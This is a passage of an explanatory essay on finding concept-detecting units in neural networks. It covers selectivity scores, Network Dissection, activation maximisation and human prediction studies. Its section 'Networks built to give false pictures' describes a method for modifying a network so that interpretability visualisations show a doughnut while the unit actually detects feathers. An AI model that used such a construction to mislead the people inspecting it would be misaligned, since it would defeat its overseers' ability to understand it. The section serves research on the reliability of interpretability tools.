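If the three categories were equally common in the test, a unit that responded at random would score about 0.33, so the first-layer edge units were barely informative. By the third layer, a typical unit in the car network detected cars well, at least when the alternatives were faces and motorbikes.

The team also trained a network on a mixture of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Nobody could say in advance which category a given unit should detect, so the team measured conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the category remains when a unit is highly active. A unit that is highly active only for cars scores 0 bits, one that is equally likely to be responding to a car or a motorbike scores 1, and one that is equally likely to be responding to any of the four categories scores 2. The scores fell from layer to layer, which means the units became more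 specific. Some second-layer units represented parts that several categories share. The published scores pool all the units, so they do not show whether the units detected cars better or worse than the other three categories.

These experiments don't establish what a network would learn from random YouTube frames. The most important difference is how often cars appear. They were in every training image in the first experiment and about a quarter of those in the second. Nobody has published the share of YouTube frames that contain a car, but it must be far lower. A network trained only on images of cars has little else for its higher units to represent.

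The images were also much tidier. Coates and colleagues object to both the car and face results of Lee's team because sorting and cropping the photographs had already separated the classes. Caltech-101's car category shows cars only from the side, so the network never had to connect the side of a car with its front.

The test was also easier. A unit that responded to any long, low shape might separate cars from faces quite well, but it would be worse at separating cars from thousands of random objects.

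The experiment makes it less likely that cars are too complicated for this general kind of unsupervised learning. The same method also learned parts of elephants and chairs, whose appearance varies a lot. Researchers later described a car unit in InceptionV1, a network trained with labels, so a single unit can detect cars. If the YouTube network really had no car unit, the reason is probably its images, its design or its training objective.

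### What a failed search has to establish

One good unit is enough to show that a network has a face detector. Showing that it has no car detector is harder, because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the network. A convincing negative result needs a method that works on another class, a suitable set of car images, and a stated limit of detection, meaning the weakest detector the search would reliably find.

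The YouTube search meets the first requirement. It found units for faces, bodies and cats, so a general fault in the procedure could not explain a failure on cars alone.

Suitable images for a car test would be hard to choose. All three successful tests used a narrow version of their concept. The cat test used only cat faces, and the body test used only pedestrians. A collection of cars photographed from every side would have been broader than either. The images also have to fit the input area of a top unit. A face fits well into a square, but a car seen from the side is much wider than it is tall, so it would be squashed or small. The distractors could also cause trouble, because the face and cat tests drew theirs at random from ImageNet, which includes many pictures of cars. If a unit correctly responded to a car left among the distractors, a car test would count that response as an error.

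The limit of detection takes some arithmetic. Suppose that a car test had the same proportions as the face test, with cars in 35.2% of the images. The hit rate is the share of cars that push a unit above its threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of distractors that do. Then:

accuracy = 64.8% × (1 − false-alarm rate) + 35.2% × hit rate

Suppose a unit responds to every side view of a car in the test set and to nothing else, and side views make up a fifth of the cars. In a test of 37,000 images, it would correctly reject all 23,974 distractors and find 2,605 of the 13,026 cars. Its accuracy would be 64.8% + 0.2 × 35.2% = 71.8%.

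This unit performs its function perfectly, but it scores below both the 74.0% that the best template reached on faces and the 72.5% from the network retrained without faces. A researcher who used either score as the standard for cars would conclude that the network had no car unit.

However, the face template is a harsh standard. The fair comparison would be with the best template for cars, but nobody has reported its score. The best templates for cats and bodies reached only about 68%, less than the side-view unit's 71.8%. That score also falls between those of the best cat units in the two networks that Coates and colleagues trained in 2013. Those units scored 73.0% and 69.4%, and the team counted both as selective for cats. Whether the side-view unit passes therefore depends on which earlier result it is compared with.

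Turning the formula around gives the share of cars that a unit would have to detect, with no false alarms at all, to match each of the scores from the 2012 experiment:

| Score to match | Accuracy | Share of cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best unit for faces, random weights | 67.0% | 6% |
| Best template for bodies | 68.1% | 9% |
| Best template for faces | 74.0% | 26% |
| Best cat unit | 74.8% | 28% |
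| Best body unit | 76.7% | 34% |
| Best face unit | 81.7% | 48% |

If a team accepts only units that beat 74.0%, it will miss even a perfect unit for any view that makes up less than about 26% of the test cars. The team could then report at most that no unit picks out more than about a quarter of the cars without false alarms, which is a much weaker claim than "the network has no car detector".

False alarms lower the limit further. Because distractors outnumber cars, each percentage point of false alarms lowers accuracy by about 0.65 points. If the side-view unit also responded to 5% of the distractors, its accuracy would fall to 68.6%. At about 11%, it would do no better than always answering "no car".

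The choice of test images has an even larger effect. The cat test contained only cat faces. If the car test had similarly contained only side views of cars, the flawless side-view unit would have scored 100%.

The figure of one fifth is only an illustration. A real unit would probably also respond to some neighbouring views, which would raise its score, and it would certainly make some mistakes. The exact share doesn't matter here, because accuracy depends on how much of the labelled category a unit covers as well as how reliable it is. A reliable unit with a narrow range can therefore have a score similar to that of a poor one.

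### Explanations that would fit a failure

If the team did search for a car unit and found none, at least four explanations are possible:

- **The network had not learned the concept.** Nothing in it, whether a single unit or a combination, distinguished cars from other things much better than a simple template could.
- **Several units each detected one view.** Five flawless units that each covered a different fifth of the cars would all score 71.8%. A further unit that responded whenever any of the five did would score 100%, but training may never have produced one.
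- **The concept was spread over many units.** No single unit would then look like a car detector, even though a weighted sum of several would identify cars well.
- **The test set was at fault.** The network might have had a good car unit that scored badly because the images were distorted, showed cars unlike those on YouTube, or included cars among the distractors.

All four explanations predict a low score for the best single unit, so a low score does not show which are true. More than one could be true at once. In the side-view example, the network has a unit for only one view, and the search misses it because the test set mixes that view with all the others.

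## Scoring a unit against labelled images

Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet that scored 0.94 out of 1 on one common measure of selectivity and 0.11 on another. A low score for cars, or a high one for faces, therefore means little unless you know what the score measures and which images were used to compute it.

### The main scores

Suppose a researcher tests a unit on three cars, which give activations of 9, 6 and 3, and on four other images, which give 7, 4, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 5, the unit gets two hits (9 and 6), one miss (3), one false alarm (7) and three correct rejections (4, 1 and 0). The usual scores combine these counts, or the activations themselves, in different ways:

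| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all images | 5/7 = 71% |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 2/3 = 67% |
| Recall, or hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 2/3 = 67% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 1/4 = 25% |
| Informedness | recall − false-alarm rate | 0.42 |
| Area under the ROC curve | share of car and non-car pairs in which the car has the higher activation | 9/12 = 0.75 |
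| Class selectivity index | (mean for cars − mean for others) / (mean for cars + mean for others) | (6 − 3) / (6 + 3) = 0.33 |

Le and colleagues used best-threshold accuracy, which is the highest accuracy that any threshold gives. In the example, no threshold gets more than five images right, and always answering "no car" gets four right.

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. A unit that responds to cars no differently from other things has an area under the curve of about 0.5, however many cars the test contains. Coates, Karpathy and Ng instead plotted precision against recall, for which the chance level is the base rate.

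Accuracy and precision depend heavily on the base rate. If the test had 100 copies of each non-car image, the unit's recall and false-alarm rate would stay the same, but it would have 100 false alarms alongside its two hits, and its precision would fall from 67% to 2%.

The class selectivity index, which Morcos and others introduced in 2018, can also be misleading. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) describes artificial cases with ten classes of 100 images each. A unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect index of 1, the same as a unit that responds to every image in one class and no others. A unit that responds strongly to every image, but always slightly more to one class, gets 0.06, even though a threshold would separate that class perfectly.

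The index can also mislead for real units. Units in AlexNet's later hidden layers have zero activation for many images, so the average for "everything else" is small and the index is high for several classes at once. In the last hidden layer, it averaged 0.85 for each unit's highest-scoring class and 0.83 for the second highest. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most was orangutans, with 14 images. The index also fails when activations can be negative, as they can in the YouTube network. Average activations of 1 for faces and −0.9 for distractors would give an index of 1.9 / 0.1 = 19, although its maximum is supposed to be 1.

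### False alarms when faces are rare

The 2012 face unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 images correctly, so it made about 6,770 errors. Le and colleagues did not report how many were misses and how many were false alarms. If the two were equally common, at about 3,385 each, the unit would have detected 9,641 of the 13,026 faces (74%) and responded to 3,385 of the 23,974 distractors (14.1%), and 74% of the images it responded to would have been faces.

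Faces made up 35% of that test. If only 3% of 10,000 images contained a face, and the unit responded to faces and to other images at the same rates as before, it would respond to 222 of the 300 faces and about 1,370 of the other 9,700 images. Only 14% of the images it responded to would contain a face.

That figure depends on the assumption of equal errors. Other ways of dividing the 6,770 errors give different results:

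| Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision on the test | Precision if 3% are faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,770 | 0 | 48% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,770 | 1,000 | 56% | 4% | 88% | 29% |
| 3,385 | 3,385 | 74% | 14% | 74% | 14% |
| 0 | 6,770 | 100% | 28% | 66% | 10% |

The cases in the first and last rows are unlikely because the activations for faces and distractors overlapped. When faces are rare, even 1,000 false alarms on the test would make most of the unit's responses wrong.

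The threshold was also chosen for a test with many faces. At a base rate of 3%, it would give an accuracy of about 86%, which is worse than the 97% from always answering "no face". With a higher threshold, the unit would raise fewer false alarms and could do better than 14%, but it would find fewer than 74% of the faces.

A response from the unit would therefore be weak evidence that a particular video frame contained a face, though none of this refutes the 2012 result.

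### Luck and photographic style

Picking the best of many units inflates the score, as the 2012 search through an untrained network showed. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) measured the same effect in four language models. Each layer of these models outputs a list of a few thousand numbers, and they treated each position in the list much like a unit. For each of up to 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they took 50 example words and looked for the position whose sign, positive or negative, best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. The best positions averaged between 0.85 and 0.88, on a scale where a position chosen in advance would score 0.5 by chance.

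They then repeated the search with random sets of 50 unrelated words. The best position still reached 0.63 to 0.65 in the highest-scoring 5% of sets, so a real concept has to score above that level.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. If a position is positive for half of all words, the share of 50 random words for which it is positive will typically differ from half by 7 percentage points, which moves the score by 0.035. Among 2,560 positions, the largest deviation will be around four times the typical one, so the highest score will be around 0.5 + 4 × 0.035 = 0.64.

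Larger tests reduce this kind of luck. With 13,026 faces, the typical deviation is under half a percentage point, so the best unit in the untrained YouTube network must have reached 67.0% for another reason. Presumably some units' random weights happened to make them respond slightly more to faces. Choosing a unit on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would remove the first kind of luck but not the second. A search through an untrained network, like the one in 2012, measures the effect of both.

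The choice of photographs can also inflate a score. The 2012 test took its faces and distractors from different collections, and collections can differ in cropping, lighting or sharpness. A unit that responds to any of these differences would look like a face detector. For example, if 95% of the face photographs and 20% of the distractors had a large object in the middle, a unit that responds to any such object would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the real face unit's accuracy.

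The cat test had the same weakness. The body test took both kinds of image from one benchmark, and its best unit still reached 76.7%. The best score fell after retraining without faces, which is further evidence against style as the main explanation. A new car test would need similar checks, especially if its cars came from sales adverts and its distractors from elsewhere.

A more direct check is to compare a photograph with a copy that has one object removed and is otherwise unchanged. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make such copies. Removing a volcano reduced one unit's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. The generator sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, and in those cases it was unclear whether the label or the edit was at fault.

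### Comparing regions instead of whole images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored units by where in an image they respond. The method is for convolutional networks, where each unit applies the same filter at every position and so produces a map of activations across the image. The test images come from Broden, a collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most of these concepts, people had marked exactly which pixels show the concept.

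For each unit, the method has four steps:

1. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept.
4. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

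The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area in both the unit's region and the labelled region / area in either one

Both areas are totals over all the relevant images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "car" covers 300, and they share 60, the IoU is 60 / (100 + 300 − 60) = 0.18. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that at least one unit detected, and called this the number of unique detectors.

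To score well, a unit has to respond in the labelled part of an image, so responding to a photograph's general style does little to raise its score. Scenes and textures are exceptions because their labels cover whole images.

A cut-off of 0.04 seems low. If the unit's region and the concept's region are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of each region is enough to pass. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best published examples reach about 0.3. In the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass 0.04 for any concept, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit.

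IoU scores are low partly because the threshold is fixed so that a unit's region covers about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 5% of the area, even a unit that responds only inside that concept can't score above about 0.1. A concept that covers more than 12.5% could hardly have a detector. A low IoU can therefore mean that the concept is large. Even when both regions cover only 0.5%, an overlap of 8% is about fifteen times what chance would give. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

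Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden had too few words for simple patterns.

### The dispute over object detectors

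Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, extended this work to more networks. Gale and colleagues, a group that includes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, then retested 49 units from three of these networks that had received the label "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses. These are the units with the highest IoU in each network:

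| Network and training labels | IoU for buses | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, others | Buses among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, places | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, places | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |

All three units responded more to buses on average, but none of the 100 images that activated the third unit most strongly contained a bus. For another unit in the same network, 58 of the top 100 did, the most for any of the 49 units, although its IoU was only 0.08. The two methods give different answers about which unit is the better bus detector, and about whether either is a bus detector at all.

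The team also examined 5,210 hidden units in AlexNet. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of the images that activated them most strongly come from one class. One of these, a unit for Monarch butterflies, had 97%. Only 8% of Monarch images activated it more than every non-Monarch image did, and no hidden unit did better on this measure.

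The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also favoured Monarchs, and Gale and colleagues write that over 99% of the images above its best threshold showed something else. That figure is the share of the unit's responses that were false alarms (one minus precision), whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of non-Monarch images that the unit responded to. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and recall can't exceed 1, so the unit's false-alarm rate was at most 9%. False alarms still made up nearly all of its responses because other images outnumber Monarchs by about 580 to 1. The 99% seems slightly too high, since a false-alarm rate of 9% would give about 65,000 false alarms and 1,241 hits, making 98% of the responses false alarms.

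The 2012 face unit has considerably lower informedness than the Monarch unit. Its score is 0.60 if misses and false alarms were equally common, and at most 0.72 however the errors were divided. On a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the Monarch unit would be right more than 95% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the Monarch unit, because Gale and colleagues used only images that AlexNet had classified correctly and because this was the best result among thousands of units and 1,000 classes. Still, anyone who accepts the face unit as a detector has little reason to reject the Monarch unit.

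Defenders of single units also point to an experiment in which Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried exactly the same information, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If the labels were due to chance, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original units.

The bus test may also have been too strict. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. This could explain some of the errors, but it probably doesn't explain why a unit would have no labelled buses among its top 100 images. Gale and colleagues accept that removing the most selective units tends to harm recognition of the matching class more than recognition of other classes. They take this as evidence that the units respond to features that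 are more common in that class.

They also suggest, as a reasonable minimum standard, that a detector should have more hits than either misses or false alarms at some threshold. At the threshold where misses and false alarms are equal, the face unit meets this standard on the 2012 test, with 9,641 hits and 3,385 of each error. At the same threshold but a base rate of 3%, it fails, with 222 hits and 1,370 false alarms. Whether a unit meets the standard depends on the images as much as on the unit, so a claim to have found a detector should include the base rate.

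### Networks trained with and without labels

Network Dissection made it possible to compare whole networks by counting their detectors. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 12 networks trained without labels, nearly all based on AlexNet. One learned to colour greyscale photographs, another to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, and another to predict the sound that goes with a video frame.

The networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. An AlexNet trained to label scenes had the largest number of unique detectors, and according to the project page of Bau and colleagues, no network trained without labels came close to those trained with them. The differences between networks often fitted their training tasks. The network that learned to colour photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input was grey, while the sound network had some detectors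 for objects and their parts.

A unit can learn to detect objects even when the network is trained without object labels. In an AlexNet trained only to name scenes, Zhou and colleagues followed one unit that matched "road" early in training and later became a car detector. Detecting cars apparently helped the network tell scenes apart.

The gap between training with and without labels narrowed as methods improved. *UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) studied contrastive training, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. A ResNet-50 trained this way without labels had more detector units than the same network trained with labels in the ordinary way. Adding labels to the contrastive method raised the number of detector units further. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest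 when only 10% of the images had labels.

The two counts can disagree because several units may detect the same concept, and because the method gives each unit only its best label. It might count a unit that responds to both cars and buses only as a bus detector. So the lack of a car detector in the count is weaker evidence that no unit detects cars than a low car score from every unit would be.

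*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) scores a network's whole output against labelled concepts, rather than one unit at a time. Among networks trained without labels, transformers scored clearly higher than the others, by a wider margin than their classification accuracy would suggest.

Nalagatla and colleagues published scores for individual groups of objects, including vehicles. They compared DINOv2, trained without labels, with ViT-Base, a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's labels. Both output 768 numbers per image, and the method again used only their signs. The table gives the best single position for five of the twelve groups. The last column is a rough estimate of what luck would produce if every position were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative:

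| Group | Test images | DINOv2, no labels | ViT-Base, labels | Typical best score from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 18 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.69 |
| Cats | 13 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.71 |
| Flowers | 11 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Vehicles | 33 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | 118 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0.58 |

Nalagatla and colleagues counted a group as detected if its best score was above 0.70. Nine of the twelve groups passed in DINOv2 and eleven in ViT-Base. But small groups can pass a fixed cut-off by luck more easily than large ones. For flowers, which had 11 images, about nine of the 768 positions should score above 0.70 by luck, and nine did in DINOv2. Dogs failed with a best score of 0.666, although a score that high is very unlikely to be luck with 118 images.

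The results for vehicles bear on the reported failure on cars. After training without labels, the best position did only slightly better than chance, and after training with labels it did clearly better. This would be expected if training without labels tended not to produce a dedicated unit for vehicles. The evidence is only suggestive, because 33 images are few and "vehicle" is much broader than "car". The networks also differed in their training images, although Nalagatla and colleagues describe the training objective as the only difference. DINOv2 learned from a different and larger set, and ViT-Base had trained on the categories that the test images came from.

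### Scoring many concepts automatically

According to Dai and colleagues, Network Dissection takes about an hour and a half to search a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor, so checking every unit against a thousand concepts is no longer difficult. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still used the method's cut-off, applying it to 512 directions (weighted combinations of units) in a ResNet-18, and counted 407 detectors for 269 concepts. Of those concepts, 165 were scenes and 66 were objects.

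Choosing which concepts to try is the harder problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several extensions for units that don't fit a single word. One searches for combinations such as "cat OR dog", another divides a unit's activations into five ranges and explains each range separately, and a third fits weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

Newer methods can also propose concepts that are not labelled in any dataset. Zaigrajew and colleagues start with the 1,000 ImageNet categories and use a language model to suggest more labels for a unit. For about a quarter of units, the best label was one of the new suggestions. With only the original list, those units would have received a worse label, or perhaps none.

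The CoSy benchmark can score a label that has no labelled photographs. It generates pictures of the concept and compares the unit's activations for these with its activations for control images. Across six networks, a newer method's labels had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.95, compared with 0.84, 0.82 and 0.76 for three earlier methods. For DINOv3, which was trained without labelled images, the figure was 0.94.

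These numbers are less impressive than they look. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the benchmark's scores fail some of the sanity checks that other researchers proposed in 2025. Their method also uses the same image generator as the benchmark, and its score dropped when they switched to another generator, though it was still higher than its rivals' scores.

In a second test, a separate network estimated how well each of a set of real images matched the label, and the team correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. The average correlation was only about 0.05. A low value is partly unavoidable for rare concepts, because the unit's small variations on thousands of unrelated images outweigh its response to a few relevant ones. Even so, a label can score 0.95 on the benchmark and explain very little of the unit's activity across a whole dataset.

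Harder distractors would help rule out wrong labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) compares the images that activate a unit with similar images that don't, so a label has to fit the difference between the two sets. If a unit responds strongly to cars on roads but only weakly to empty roads, "road" is no longer a plausible label.

*What is Missing?* (2026) studies units that respond to the absence of a concept. A unit that is active for everything except cars would have an area under the ROC curve near 0 for cars. A search that keeps only the highest scores would discard it, even though it separates cars from other images as well as a unit that scores 1. Nalagatla and colleagues avoid this by counting a unit that is reliably inactive for a concept as equal to one that is reliably active for it. The 2012 search counted only activations above a threshold as "face", so it would have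 missed a unit that is inactive only for faces.

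## Finding the images that excite a unit most

Researchers can start from a unit rather than a list of concepts, by finding the inputs that activate it most and then working out what those inputs have in common. The inputs can be real images from a dataset or artificial ones computed to activate the unit. Le and colleagues used both kinds for their face unit after finding it with the labelled search. The famous cat picture of 2012 was a computed image.

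### Real images

To collect top-activating examples, a researcher runs a whole dataset through the network and looks at the few images that activate the unit most. This needs no labels, and it can reveal concepts nobody would have listed in advance, such as the tilted tool-like objects that Dean described. It would also show what the imaginary side-view unit detects, because its top images would be cars in profile.

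The top images reveal little about the rest of the unit's behaviour, as the Monarch unit in AlexNet showed. The 48 images that Le and colleagues published for the face unit are only 0.13% of the test set. A unit that responds most to buses and a little less to cars might have no cars among its top images, even if it separates cars from nearly everything else.

The top images can also share things that have no effect on the unit, such as the road under most cars. Le and colleagues add that the very highest activations may partly reflect noise.

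### Computed images

Activation maximisation replaces the dataset with a calculation. If f(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the problem is:

maximise f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without some limit of this kind, the program could often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. (The 2012 paper prints "arg min" in its formula, evidently a slip, since the text describes maximising.)

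In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The program works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation (the gradient), moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, rescales the image to length 1, and repeats:

x ← x + step size × gradient, then x ← x / ‖x‖

The small edge detector from the start, with weights of +1 for two left pixels and −1 for two right pixels and a bias of −0.5, shows how this works. Brightness is now measured from mid-grey, so dark pixels are negative. The program starts from a single bright pixel and uses a step size of 0.5:

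| Step | Left pixels (top, bottom) | Right pixels (top, bottom) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.87, 0.29 | −0.29, −0.29 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.41 | −0.41, −0.41 | 1.43 |
| Best possible | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1.50 |

After two steps the picture is already a recognisable edge. The gradient is the same at every step here, because the unit just adds up weighted pixels. In a deep network the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at each step. The program can also get stuck on a picture that no small change improves, even though a very different picture would give a higher activation.

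Deep networks have a worse problem in practice. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to the method, reports that optimising without further constraints produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit still responds to strongly. This seems to happen partly because pooling layers, and filters that skip positions, create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

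Researchers have used three main kinds of constraint to make the pictures legible. One is to blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third is to restrict the search to images from a second network trained to generate realistic ones. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) got clearer pictures by combining several early constraints. The generator gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

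A computed picture can help separate what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it. For one unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the picture in *Feature Visualization* seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When the program computed several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling each other, some had no eyes and showed mostly the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the unit most were consistent with a response to fur texture, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. A labelled search might well have recorded this unit as a dog detector.

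The same technique produced pictures of cats, foxes and car bodies for another unit, so that unit is polysemantic. A single picture might not have shown the car bodies.

### Predicting a unit's response

If such pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1, treating each filter's whole activation map as one unit. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly, usually alongside others that activated it very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. People who saw no reference images were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

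Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second:

| Reference images | Real photographs | Computed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

The real photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, beat the computed pictures in every condition. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units hand-picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones. Most people who saw the 2012 cat picture had one computed picture to go on, as in the last row.

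Someone can answer correctly by matching colours or textures, without being able to name a concept that the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants got the answer right. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking one of the two photographs from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and over 1,900 online participants. About 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed every quality check. With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Larger networks were no easier to understand. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, but its units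 were, if anything, harder to predict. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million also made no practical difference.

The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same reference images but taking the test photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with real references and nearly to chance with computed ones. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 in 100 images do, so the harder test still used images far from the middle of the range. Some of the drop is natural, because the two photographs differ less in activation. But units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy in the harder test.

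Zimmermann and colleagues also considered whether the test was unfair because the top images might form a separate group with its own cause. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. What people learn from the images that excite a unit most therefore seems to apply only to a small part of its activation range, even when the distribution shows no break between that part and the rest.

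### Networks built to give false pictures

In the human tests, computed pictures helped less than photographs but more than no pictures at all. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that computed pictures can also be completely wrong. They modified InceptionV1 so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation for that unit produces a picture of a doughnut.

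The trick starts with an existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D. The team trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for computed pictures, which is easy because a computed picture starts as noise and never looks quite like a photograph. Three new units then combine these outputs, with k set to some large number:

- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

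Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, the same as the feather unit. During activation maximisation E is 0, which makes C 0 and A equal to D. The program changes the pixels to raise A and produces an image of a doughnut.

When the team gave every unit in the last layer a false picture in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they added units that stay at zero for natural images and respond only to the much higher activations that computed pictures produce. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

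Nobody has suggested that the YouTube network contained anything like this, so a check on an unmodified network is more relevant here. Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures computed for InceptionV1's output units, whose classes are known. They compared the activations these pictures caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs, on a scale where two photographs of the same class have a similarity of 1 and photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, a computed picture of a class scored around 0 against photographs of that class, about the same as a photograph of something else would. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only one method of computing pictures and only output units, so hidden units might give different results.

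The team also proved that, for neural networks in general, any rule for predicting a unit's activations from its strongest and weakest pictures will be wrong by at least half the unit's range for some unit and some image. For example, two units can have the same strongest picture, at an activation of 10, and the same weakest picture, at 0, while one gives 9 for most cars and the other gives 1. Someone who sees only those two pictures can't tell the units apart. In the worst case, always guessing the midpoint, 5 in this example, does as well as any rule based on the two pictures.

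The pictures therefore come with no guarantee, but they can still be useful for typical units, as the human tests showed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis. In a search for a car unit, a computed picture of a car would be a good reason to test that unit on labelled photographs, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that no car unit exists.

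### A unit that changes its meaning

Real examples can mislead too, because they depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated individual units in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection of text, but never the same one:

| Source of sentences | Top sentences for unit 221 |
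|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Describe an event on a particular date |
| Novels | Describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two people looked at lists of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether a list showed top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for units and in 14% of the random lists. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of units). Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

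Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar activations tend to have similar subjects. So the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction often come from one small cluster and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents a concept. Ranking also produces a top ten even when no sentence in the collection contains what the unit responds to.

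Image networks seem less prone to this. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions look meaningful less often than single units do, which fits the result for random mixtures in Network Dissection. Still, the remedy that Bolukbasi and colleagues propose, repeating the search on several datasets, also applies to images. A unit whose top images are all cars in a collection of street scenes may have quite different top images in a collection of kitchens and living rooms.

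### Descriptions written by language models

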